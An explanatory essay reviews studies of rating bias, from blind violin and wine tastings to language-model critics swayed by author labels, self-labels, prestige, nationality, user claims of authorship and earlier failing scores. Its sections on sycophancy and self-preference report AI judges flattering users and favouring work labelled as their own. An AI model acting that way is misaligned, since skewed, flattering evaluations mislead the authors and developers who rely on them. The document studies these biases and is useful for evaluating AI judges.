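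The weak point is that each experiment compares only three new violins with three old ones, however many people listen. The selection may also have favoured the new ones. In New York, the researchers chose them from 15 candidates through blind trials, whereas two of the three Stradivari violins were the only additional ones they could get. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* questions live tests altogether, because listeners forget one sound while hearing the next and the violins may differ in loudness. It cites blind tests that favoured Stradivari, in which listeners could switch freely between recordings of the instruments.

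None of these experiments included a comparison group that knew which violin was the Stradivari, so they provide a blind baseline but can't show how much the famous name adds to a listener's rating. The name matters a great deal to a collector, who is also buying a piece of history, but it is irrelevant to which violin sounds better in a hall.

### Wine with and without its price

Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, gave 20 people sips of wine in a brain scanner and told them a price for each. The participants thought they were tasting five wines, but there were only three. The researchers presented a $90 wine as costing $90 or $10, and a $5 wine as costing $5 or $45. People rated the same wine as more pleasant when told it cost more, and activity rose in a brain region that tracks how pleasant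 an experience is.

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings and found that people who didn't know the price enjoyed expensive wines slightly less, on average, than cheaper ones. There were signs that tasters with wine training enjoyed the expensive wines more.

The scans suggest that people may have enjoyed the wine more when they thought it was expensive, so a higher rating may be an honest and accurate report of their enjoyment. But it is a poor prediction of how good the wine will taste to someone who paid a different price or doesn't know the price, which is what readers of a wine guide need to know.

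Hiding the price does not make tasters consistent. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson reported tests of 65 to 70 expert judges a year over four years. Each panel received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle, without knowing which were repeats. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold.

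These judges saw no labels, so their inconsistency was noise, which blinding does not reduce. A winery that enters such a competition is judged impartially, but its result may still depend a lot on luck. Hodgson's repeated samples also show how much scores can vary for the same wine. Any test of a price label's effect has to allow for that variation.

### Art and writing labelled as AI-made

Researchers have also used false labels to study attitudes to machine-made art. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings, some of them randomly labelled as human work. Participants rated the paintings labelled as human work higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, real differences in quality can't explain the higher ratings.

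Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested readers without expertise in poetry on poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath, and on ChatGPT's imitations. The readers correctly guessed whether a poem was human or AI-generated 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, the researchers told some readers that a poem was by a human, told others that it was by AI, and told the rest nothing. Readers rated the AI poems more highly overall, but they gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated, whoever had really written them. In an experiment based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, both people and language models favoured text labelled as human-written.

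Whether this preference is a bias depends on what the readers were rating. A poem's rhythm is the same whoever wrote it, so a lower score for rhythm under an AI label looks like an error. A lower score for profundity or worth is less clearly an error. Someone may value a painting partly because a person worked on it or meant something by it, and some philosophers hold that a work's origin is part of its value. For that person, an AI label is relevant information, and their mistake in these experiments was believing a false label.

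Amateur readers may also prefer AI poems because they are easier to follow, so experts' judgements matter. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared them in pairs without knowing the source. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of the AI text (1 would mean no preference). When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

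The experts who earlier preferred human writing may not have been fully blind to its source. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from the further-trained models, so experienced readers may also have recognised some of the first group. They might have marked those excerpts down because they guessed that a machine wrote them, or because the clichés that gave them away are faults in themselves.

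## How author labels and the user's stake move AI critics

Like the expert readers, an AI critic may recognise machine-made prose without being told. Researchers must therefore separate the label from the writing to measure an author label's effect on a critic. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this for people and language models by putting the labels on the wrong texts.

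### The same passages under true and swapped labels

Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. The passages included a haiku, a sonnet and a version in Cockney dialect. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each from a plain account of the story and a short instruction about the style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions better matched the style.

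One group of judges saw no labels, a second saw the true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third saw those labels swapped. The table shows how often judges chose GPT-4's passage. The last two rows come from follow-up tests that used different wording and included only the models.

| Judges and wording of the labels | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift (swapped minus true) |
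|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models, original wording | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

If judges ignored the labels, GPT-4's share would be about the same in every column. With true labels alone, a low share could mean that judges disliked the label or that they disliked the writing. Swapping the labels distinguishes these explanations because the passages stay the same. The resulting shift combines two changes, though, since GPT-4's passage gains the human label and Queneau's loses it. Among the models, the original labels lowered GPT-4's share by about 20 points from the blind baseline when they were true and raised it by about 15 when they were false.

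The original labels also contrasted a celebrated author with a piece of software, so Haverals and Martin tried other wording. They describe the new shifts as comparable to the first, but neutral labels reduced the models' shift by a third, and calling the AI "award-winning" reduced it by over two-fifths. Queneau's name, or the word "generated", probably explains part of the original effect, but most of the effect remained without them. The claim that models are 2.5 times as biased as people holds only for the original labels, because people never saw the others.

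All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, shifted most. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points, so the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4's prose.

Labels tended to matter less when the models clearly favored one passage. Without labels, no model chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation", and it won only about 10% of choices with either true or swapped labels. The models were more evenly split on the Cockney versions, choosing GPT-4's 59% of the time without labels, 23% with true labels and 90% with swapped labels.

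### How the label changes the reasons

The models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the translator's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when the labels on the Cockney passages were true, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped.

Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 cases in which the same model had compared the same two passages under both sets of labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of them. When a model discussed how well the passages followed the style's rules in both comparisons, it switched which passage it favored on that point in 30.1% of cases. When it discussed clarity both times, it switched in only 9.0%.

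The models chose first and explained afterwards, so their explanations don't reveal how they decided. The explanations still matter to an author who receives comments rather than a score. A comment that the dialect sounds forced looks like an observation about the text, and the author can't tell that a different label might have produced the opposite comment.

A clear rule did not always stop author labels from swaying the models. One exercise, a lipogram, bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this attempt in 11 of 38 comparisons when they knew that GPT-4 had written it, and in 23 of 36 when they thought a human had. One model praised it for leaving out the letter. People were less likely to choose it under the human label, though only about 30 people saw each version. Language models are bad at noticing individual letters, so they judged by impression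 even though any reader could check the rule.

### Ratings of stories and questions about their content

A choice between two passages shows that a label matters, but not how much it would change a score. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) asked for ratings instead. They had ChatGPT write three Italian children's stories in the style of Roald Dahl, then told four models that the author was a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label.

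On a seven-point scale, the models rated the stories 5.34 for beauty under the human label and 4.92 under the AI label, and 3.21 and 2.55 for excitement. On a five-point scale, they rated the story's chances of winning a literary prize 3.09 for a human author, 2.71 for the collaboration and 2.35 for an AI. The lower prize ratings may be accurate forecasts, because a jury might hesitate to honour a machine. But that hesitation wouldn't explain why the models also rated the stories as more boring under the AI label.

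The labels hardly affected answers to yes-or-no questions about what the stories contained. Models reported discrimination based on looks in 65.0% of questionnaires under the human label and 62.0% under the AI label. For violence, the figures were 33.0% and 30.7%. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that such questions leave less room for opinion, but a yes-or-no answer also can't show a small shift in judgment. When the models rated overall inclusiveness on a five-point scale, the human label raised the score from 3.83 to 4.08.

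The experiment had no unlabelled condition, so it can't show whether the human label helped or the AI label hurt. The models completed 3,600 questionnaires but read only three stories.

### Labels for the critic's own work

Many researchers have reported self-preference, in which a model rates its own output above equally good output from others. This is surprising if models mark down AI writing. Self-preference is hard to establish with ordinary text because a model may recognise its own style, and a strong model may write better and deserve the higher score.

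Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the first problem by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models' preferences differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the models had not written any of the sentences, so they could not recognise their own selections by writing style.

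All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without author labels. The four criteria were originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story would be worth telling) and dimensionality (how much the constraints depend on one another). Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

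Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for how severe each judge was and how good each model's selections were. Judges still rated their own selections 0.18 points higher. This advantage fell to practically zero when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of these judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Because excluding judges can skew the result, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect differ between them. Again they found no significant self-preference on average. But the effect varied a lot between judges, so some may still have favoured their own selections while others rated theirs more harshly.

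In the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally in the blind condition, one of its own and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection again, three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with "another language model". The first label earned higher scores on every criterion:

| Criterion | Advantage of "your own selection" (7-point scale) |
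|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 0.57 |
| Originality | 0.53 |
| Tellability | 0.32 |
| Coherence | 0.29 |

Scores did not differ significantly by who had actually made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for others' work, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

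The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Because the bias raised some scores and lowered others, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct it.

A model can also infer from the layout of a conversation that a piece of work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged code and other actions more leniently when these appeared in their own earlier turns than when a user presented them in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the work did not by itself cause this leniency. The effect was strongest when the model really had produced the work.

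### Prestige, CVs and nationality

Peer reviewers gave a paper better marks when it carried a famous name. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested whether AI reviewers do the same, using 165 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed three versions of each paper: one without author details, one with affiliations to highly ranked institutions, and one with affiliations to invented institutions that sounded small.

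Affiliation made almost no difference to the scores. Qwen averaged 7.43 out of 10 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for prestigious institutions and 7.38 for obscure ones. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi had also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Compared with anonymous papers, the odds that a model caught an error were 1.09 times as high with a prestigious affiliation and 1.04 times as high with an obscure one, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

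Alharbi concludes that there was no evidence of affiliation bias. But the AI reviewers barely responded to quality either. When they read the anonymous papers without figures, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. With ordinary instructions, the models also missed 88% of the planted errors. A critic that scores all papers about the same will score papers from famous universities the same way, so the result doesn't show that a more discerning critic would ignore prestige.

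In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models score abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, then score them again with either an invented CV for the first author or a famous researcher's name. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall, perhaps because it contained less information about researchers and institutions.

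Many abstracts already had the top score of 5, so a famous name could not raise them. For their detailed results, Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases among the abstracts with the lowest original scores and decreases among those with the highest. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle when anything about the prompt changes, and the experiment did not test the effect of adding irrelevant text. Some of the changes might have appeared even with a CV that said nothing about the author's standing.

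An author's stated nationality can also affect a model's ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, once without a source and once under each of nine attributions. Without a source, agreement was generally above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points out of 100. Its drop on international politics was 24 points.

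One example suggests why. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning relied on the assumption that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle, and it faulted the statement for not doing so. The 0% therefore reflected a mismatch between the opinion and the supposed author, not the quality of the argument.

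Germani and Spitale also told each model that it had written the statements itself. Three of the four models then agreed less with the statements, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found for story constraints.

### Why the results disagree

Labels also moved scores for scientific abstracts and research proposals, so their effect isn't limited to judgements of creative work, as the audit and the yes-or-no questions about the Italian stories might suggest. The effect may depend instead on whether the critic can settle the question by checking. A model can find a violent scene in a story by reading it, and a contradiction between two numbers is there whoever the authors are. This would also explain the lipogram result, since the models apparently couldn't check the lipogram reliably.

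The task may also explain why the two experiments conflict on self-labels. A model that agrees with a political statement is taking a position, and it may become more cautious when told that the position is already its own. It takes no such position when it scores a set of story constraints. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and labels.

Wording has some effect, as the follow-up tests with Queneau's passages showed. Chae and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the name Claude on a text raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so scores can depend on the reputation of the model named. Prominence may matter too, since an affiliation is a small detail in a full research paper, while a CV next to a short abstract is hard to overlook. However, none of these studies tested the same label at different lengths.

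Differences between models explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. One of the audit's two reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is a close relative of Qwen 2.5 72B, which favoured human labels in the experiment with Queneau's passages, so the same model family appears on both sides. Labels affect newer models too, since the ones Chae and colleagues tested were much more recent than Haverals and Martin's.

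Much of the apparent difference in the size of the label effects comes from the scales used. In the main experiment with story constraints, the average label effect was 0.43 points, or about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7. The human label raised beauty ratings of the Italian stories by almost the same amount. A slight preference is enough to decide between two nearly tied passages, so a small label effect can produce a 34-point shift in choices. In the audit, the difference between prestigious and obscure institutions was below 1% of the scale. This effect really was smaller than those in the other experiments, and the most likely reason seems to be the reviewers' lack of sensitivity.

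### When the user says "I wrote this"

Users seldom tell a critic that a text is by GPT-4 or a Nobel laureate. They are more likely to say that they wrote it or like it. The critic may respond with sycophancy, telling users what they appear to want to hear.

The standard test comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) places among the early work on sycophancy. They asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, adding a remark that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. Comments were more positive when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it or had not written it. Those assistants are now several generations old, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how strongly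 a current critic would react.

Whether the user wrote the text should affect at most how gently the critic words its comments. Measuring how positive those comments sound can't show whether the critic softened its wording or left out a criticism. Whether the user likes the text is some evidence about the quality of a story, but almost none about a maths solution. A critic that becomes harsher about a correct proof because the user dislikes it is clearly making a mistake.

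Newer tests extend the idea beyond feedback on a text. Some measure how quickly a model gives up its position under repeated pressure, and others measure how far it flatters the user's self-image. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes research in which AI systems approved of users' behaviour towards other people more often than human advisers did.

It is less clear how much flattering feedback harms the work. In an experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised a piece of writing after an AI commented on it in one of four styles. Average quality rose by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective style and by 0.24 with the most sycophantic one, but the four groups did not differ significantly after adjusting for first-draft quality. People revised more after objective comments, adding about 15 words on average, compared with 7 after mildly sycophantic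 ones.

This is mildly reassuring for a single round of revision, but it doesn't cover how praise can persuade an author that a weak draft is finished, which may do more harm.

Making a critic less responsive to the user can also make it less responsive to reliable sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted an answer because the user endorsed it with how often they did so because a reliable outside source endorsed it. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models). The models became less likely to change their answers in general, even when the new answer was right.

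The experiment used questions with correct answers, but authors could run into the same problem. Suppose a critic complains that a narrator contradicts herself, and the author replies that the narrator is lying in the first scene. The author has a stake, but the reply may still be a good reason to withdraw the complaint.

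## How an earlier score pulls the next one

An earlier score, unlike an author's reply to a criticism, gives the critic no reasons to consider. A critic that sees "2.5 out of 5" can't tell whether the first reader disliked the ending or misread it, so it can only decide how far to trust the number. People tend to shift their judgments towards such numbers even without grounds, and language models often do too, though not always in the same way.

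### Two accounts of anchoring

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people adjust too little from the anchor. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes this adjustment as mental work, and cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted even less. People stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, so a reader who starts from 2.5 and would consider any score between 3 and 4 plausible for the short story will stop near 3.

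The other main account, called selective accessibility, is that an anchor changes which facts come to mind. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether Germany's average annual temperature is higher or lower than 20°C. People test the idea that it is 20°C, which brings to mind facts that fit, presumably warm summers more than cold winters. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. That could be why a reader who has seen the 2.5 would count the slow opening against the story.

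Anchoring may happen because people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, in which case more effort should help. Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that the anchor brings to mind evidence that fits it. More thought may then only turn up more of the same kind of evidence, and the reader would have to look deliberately for evidence against the anchor. Research favours this second explanation, at least for anchors that someone else supplies. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment.

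Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, discuss another possibility, that an anchor changes how people use the rating scale without changing their opinion of the work. That would be the least harmful kind of anchoring for an author who wants comments, because the comments could be sound even if the anchor had shifted the score.

### Estate agents, judges and scientists

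In a 1987 experiment, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to tour a house and value it, and varied the list price they saw. Both groups gave higher valuations when the list price was higher. According to interest.co.nz, 81% of the agents said that the price had not affected their decision, compared with 63% of the non-experts. Expertise may therefore have made the agents more confident that the list price had not influenced them, even though it had. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later found that professional agents' estimates moved two-thirds as far as the list prices did (an anchoring index of 0.67).

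A list price is normally some evidence of what a house is worth, but even irrelevant numbers can affect judgments. *The debiasing paradox* describes an experiment in which numbers from dice significantly shifted judges' sentences. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes another in which judges set damages for a serious injury. Judges who first had to rule on whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum for federal courts awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for judges who didn't consider the minimum.

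Reviews disagree about whether irrelevant numbers influence judgments as much as relevant ones. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* repeats a warning that they can, but a meta-analysis of 45 legal experiments, cited in *The debiasing paradox*, found larger effects for relevant anchors. If the meta-analysis is right, legal decision-makers give irrelevant numbers less weight but don't ignore them.

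Bornmann and Ganser asked 12,041 researchers to rate a paper they had once cited on a scale from 1 to 100. Some first had to say whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than their access code for the survey, a random number from 1 to 99. Their ratings rose by about 1 point for every ten points on the code, or by 0.7 if they knew that the code was there as an anchor. That is an anchoring index of 0.07 to 0.10, much weaker than the wheel of fortune's 0.36. Knowing the paper better did not reduce the effect. In an earlier survey, researchers only had to type in the code, and it had no effect, so the effect may come from making the comparison.

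### Reviewers who see a score before their final one

Academic reviewers often submit a score, read the authors' reply and then decide whether to change the score. Authors complain that reviewers rarely do. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether reviewers anchor on their first scores.

In one experiment, 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, reviewed an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. For half of them, the animation was stuck on a frame that showed an improvement of less than 2%. After they gave their scores, the experimenter blamed a fault in the web page and showed them the working chart, with an improvement of over 33%. Reviewers had no reason to penalise the authors for this fault, so without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of people who saw the working chart from the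 start.

| Average rating | Stuck chart | Same reviewers after the correction | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| How well the evidence supports the conclusions, 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were close to the target, and the researchers found no significant anchoring, but the trial was too small to rule it out. Liu and colleagues measured the gap as the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher score than one from the stuck-chart group, counting ties as half. For the overall score, this chance was 59% before the correction and 50% after it, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 61%. Because the interval includes the original 59%, the result is compatible with complete adjustment and with almost none. The ratings of the evidence are more informative. For these, the chance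 fell from 64% to 49%, and the upper limit of the interval was 59%, below the original 64%.

These reviewers also had no reputation to defend, because no colleague saw them change their minds. Their anchor was their own opinion of a paper they had read, while an AI critic usually starts from someone else's score.

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how other people's scores influenced 369 reviewers in two competitions for medical research grants. After scoring the proposals, most reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then revise their own. The scales had eight or nine points. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. In a small control group that saw no other scores, nobody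 changed their score.

The researchers conclude that negative information has more influence, but part of the difference comes from the ends of the scale, where reviewers could be shown only higher or only lower scores. Among proposals with middling first scores, the changes were much closer in size, at −0.63 and +0.56.

The reviewers' explanations suggest how the low scores influenced them. When reviewers saw lower scores, 85% of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, mostly its weaknesses, compared with 62% when they saw similar scores. One reviewer lowered a score from 5 to 3, explaining that the applicants had not controlled for a confounding factor. This fits selective accessibility. The flaw may have been real, but the reviewer looked for it because of an invented score, and would not have marked down an equally flawed proposal after seeing a higher invented score.

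In *Social Influence among Experts*, a working paper about the first of these competitions, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues report that very highly cited reviewers updated their scores 24% less often than others, and women 13% more often than men. A panel that shares its scores therefore gives extra weight to the reviewers least willing to change theirs.

Live discussion may not have the same effect as an earlier score. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first argument in a discussion has disproportionate influence and found no evidence that it does. Arguments may have less influence because reviewers can answer them, which they can't do with a bare score.

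### Eight language models and a failing score

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the most detailed test of earlier scores on AI judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. Eight other models scored these texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- with no information about earlier evaluations
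- with a note that the text was a revision
- with that note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number from 0 to 3.99. The researchers kept it below 4, the mark for acceptance, because they had in mind a system that re-evaluates only rejected work. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's word choices are). Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

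The table compares the condition that included an earlier score to the one with no information. The last column gives the change in the share of scores that reached 4.

| Model | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptances (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
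| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though two of the drops were tiny. The changes in acceptances for the last two models could easily be chance. Model size does not explain the differences, since the smallest Llama's scores shifted far more than the largest's. Gemma's scores barely fell, yet it accepted noticeably fewer texts, presumably because many of its scores were already close to 4. None of these models is among today's strongest, and the large number of calls does not make up for having only 20 texts. Claude's interval is wide because its shift depended heavily on which text it read.

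The average shift was only −0.05 for code reviews, compared with −0.28 for creative writing, −0.32 for summaries and −0.34 for factual answers. Author labels seemed to matter less when a critic could settle the question by checking. The code review result fits that pattern, but factual answers shifted the most even though a model can often check a fact. With five texts in each category, the differences may also depend on the particular texts.

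The average shift was −0.23 even when the researchers looked only at cases with an ordinary average between 3 and 4.5. This suggests that scores shifted downward not just because those near 5 have more room to fall than to rise.

### Whether the number itself matters

When Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score one piece of creative writing, its scores averaged 5.00 with no information, 4.80 when the model was told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it was also given an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, with practically no difference between earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like response. If the model anchored as people do, an earlier score of 3.9 should have lowered its score less than a 1.0. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker threshold-like response, and the earlier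 score had almost no effect on the two larger Llama models.

This looks more like a reaction to being told that the text had failed before than a pull towards a number. But even GPT-4.1 doesn't always react this way. On a summary that the researchers used for another test, the score it gave rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which is not far from the anchoring index in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

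The design can't separate these explanations. The prompt with the earlier score also contained an attempt number and a differently arranged block of metadata, so some of the drop may come from those. A version with an irrelevant number in the same place would help isolate the cause. Because every earlier score was a failing one, the experiment also can't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

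### Reasoning step by step, and warnings

The researchers used that summary to test two instructions for GPT-4.1, one to analyse each criterion separately before scoring and the other to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instruction | Score with no metadata | Score with metadata | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
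| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect, and step-by-step analysis increased it. If anchors work by influencing which evidence a model selects, a longer analysis could give the model more chances to find evidence that fits the anchor, but a test on one text can't establish that.

The warning stopped the score from following the size of the earlier number, but the model still scored the text lower whenever the metadata was there. The warning also raised scores both with and without the metadata, so the rise from 3.82 to 4.04 in the scores with metadata does not mean that it removed half the bias.

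Results were different for data from a company's system for checking marketing messages. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 messages into three categories, and people had already determined the right answers. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong one, so showing the label and its metadata prevented about half of the corrections. Telling GPT-4.1 only that this was a revision had no such effect.

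The classifier had labeled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for these, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 answers that were right without the label, 17 changed to the wrong one shown. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the label. But on the older classifier's errors, corrections fell from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning, so a developer can't assume that a warning that works for one task will work for another.

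### What a panel loses

People often ask for a second score so that they can average it with the first. Suppose that two judges score the same draft and that their errors are independent, each with a variance of 1. The average of their scores then has a variance of

(1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

Now suppose that the second judge sees the first score, *x*, and moves halfway towards it from the score they would have given, *y*. The average becomes

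(*x* + (*x* + *y*)/2) / 2 = 0.75*x* + 0.25*y*

and its variance is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. An average of *n* independent judges has a variance of 1/*n*, so this panel of two is worth 1/0.625 = 1.6 judges.

If the second judge moves a fraction *w* of the distance toward the first judge's score, the panel is equivalent to 2/(1 + *w*²) independent judges. Small movements reduce this number only slightly. At *w* = 0.27, GPT-4.1's rate on the summary, two judges are still equivalent to about 1.86. At *w* = 1, the second judge repeats the first judge's score, so the panel is equivalent to one judge.

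When the second judge moves halfway toward the first score, the average becomes less accurate, but the loss is hard to notice because the typical gap between the two scores halves and the panel looks more certain. Any bias in the first score also affects the average more, since that score now makes up three-quarters of it instead of half.

### When following an earlier score is right

Moving toward the first score can improve the second judge's own score. A score halfway between *x* and *y* has a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, so someone who reads only the second score is better off if the judge takes the first into account. But anyone who averages the two scores counts the first judge's errors twice.

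Following an earlier score makes sense when that score carries information about this version of the work and nobody will count it again. How far to move depends on how reliable each judge is. If the judges' errors are independent, with variance *a* for the first judge and *b* for the second, the best weight for the first score is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Teplitskiy and colleagues use a similar model and point out that the weight doesn't depend on whether the other score is higher or lower than the reviewer's own. A reviewer who responds more to low scores than to high ones needs another reason, such as a belief that the harsher reviewer spotted a flaw.

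By this standard, the labels in the marketing system had some value, since the older classifier was right about half the time when choosing among three categories. But a second check is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, and it can't do that if it is swayed by the first one's labels.

A score for a different piece of work can also help, because it shows a judge how to use the scale without giving a verdict on the work being judged. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 questions, each with four answers of which one was best. A model scored the answers from 1 to 10 and gave the best answer the only top score on 71.7% of the questions. Adding one scored example to the prompt raised this by 1 to 2 percentage points. An example from another subject area worked about as well as one from the same area, which suggests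 that the model learned mainly about the scale rather than the subject.

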